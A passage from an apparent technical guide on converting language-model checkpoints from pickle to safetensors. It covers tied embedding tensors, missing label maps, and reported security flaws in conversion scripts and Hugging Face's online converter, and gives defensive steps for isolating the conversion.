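Many language models use one tensor in two places, to convert tokens to vectors at the input and to score tokens at the output. In the smallest version of GPT-2, this tensor has 50,257 × 768 weights, which take up about 154 megabytes at four bytes each.

When two names in a checkpoint refer to the same tensor, pickle preserves the sharing, but safetensors doesn't allow tensors to overlap. A converter therefore has to leave out one of the names or write the numbers twice. If it leaves one out, the comparison in step 6 will report a missing tensor even though no numbers have been lost, and the model's code has to restore the link. If it writes both, the model gives the same answers, but further training could make the two copies differ unless the code links them again. The researcher should list the shared names before converting.

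Library updates can also change how a model treats these tensors. DepScope lists a change in Transformers that links the two tensors even when a checkpoint contains both. If an old checkpoint has different numbers under the two names, the new version may replace one set with the other. The file would still load and its hash would still match, but the model's outputs could change. Comparing them with reference outputs from the original software would reveal this.

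### Custom classes

If a restricted loader rejects a checkpoint because of custom classes, the researcher can check and approve each class, or try PickleBall if it supports the library. The researcher can also load the file without restrictions on the isolated machine and save only plain data from it. Everything that leaves the machine should then be treated as suspect, which makes the direct comparison with the `data/` entries more important.

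Extracting the tensors may not be enough to preserve a model saved as a pickle. If a classifier's pickle also holds the list that maps output 0 to "negative" and output 1 to "positive", users who have only the safetensors file will have all the weights but won't know which label each output stands for. Whoever converts the file can save the list as JSON. Objects with their own methods are harder to replace because they need the original library's code. Casey and colleagues found one proposed code change that turned off saving in safetensors because the model couldn't support it.

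### Unsafe and faulty converters

Many research groups publish models in their own layouts, and Transformers includes scripts that convert some of these to its standard layout. The scripts are most useful for old checkpoints, but they can be dangerous because they have to open the original file.

Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers X-CLIP Checkpoint Conversion Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) describes a flaw in the script that converts checkpoints of X-CLIP, a model that matches videos with text. A malicious checkpoint could run code with the permissions of whoever converted it. The researchers reported the flaw on 9 December 2025 to a bug bounty programme, which rejected it as out of scope. The vendor closed the case as a duplicate of another report. The advisory of 18 December lists no fix and recommends only restricting use of the product.

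HiddenLayer, a security company cited by Casey and colleagues, showed in February 2024 that an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's online safetensors converter by submitting a malicious PyTorch file. The hijacked converter could then return altered weights in a valid safetensors file.

Conversion can also introduce accidental errors. Casey and colleagues read 27 of the conversion tool's proposals with at least two human comments and found that checking the new file was a major concern. One user said the converted file always behaved like the ordinary model instead of the refined version they had submitted. Hugging Face's developers confirmed the tool checks the model's output but not its hidden states, the values it passes between layers.

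A user who needs one of the Transformers scripts can reduce the risk by splitting the conversion into two steps. On the isolated machine, the user first opens the pickle with a restricted loader and saves the tensors as safetensors under their original names. The user then edits the script to read that file, so that it only has to rename and rearrange tensors. A list of the old and new names lets anyone check the result against the original, including any tensors the script deliberately split or joined.
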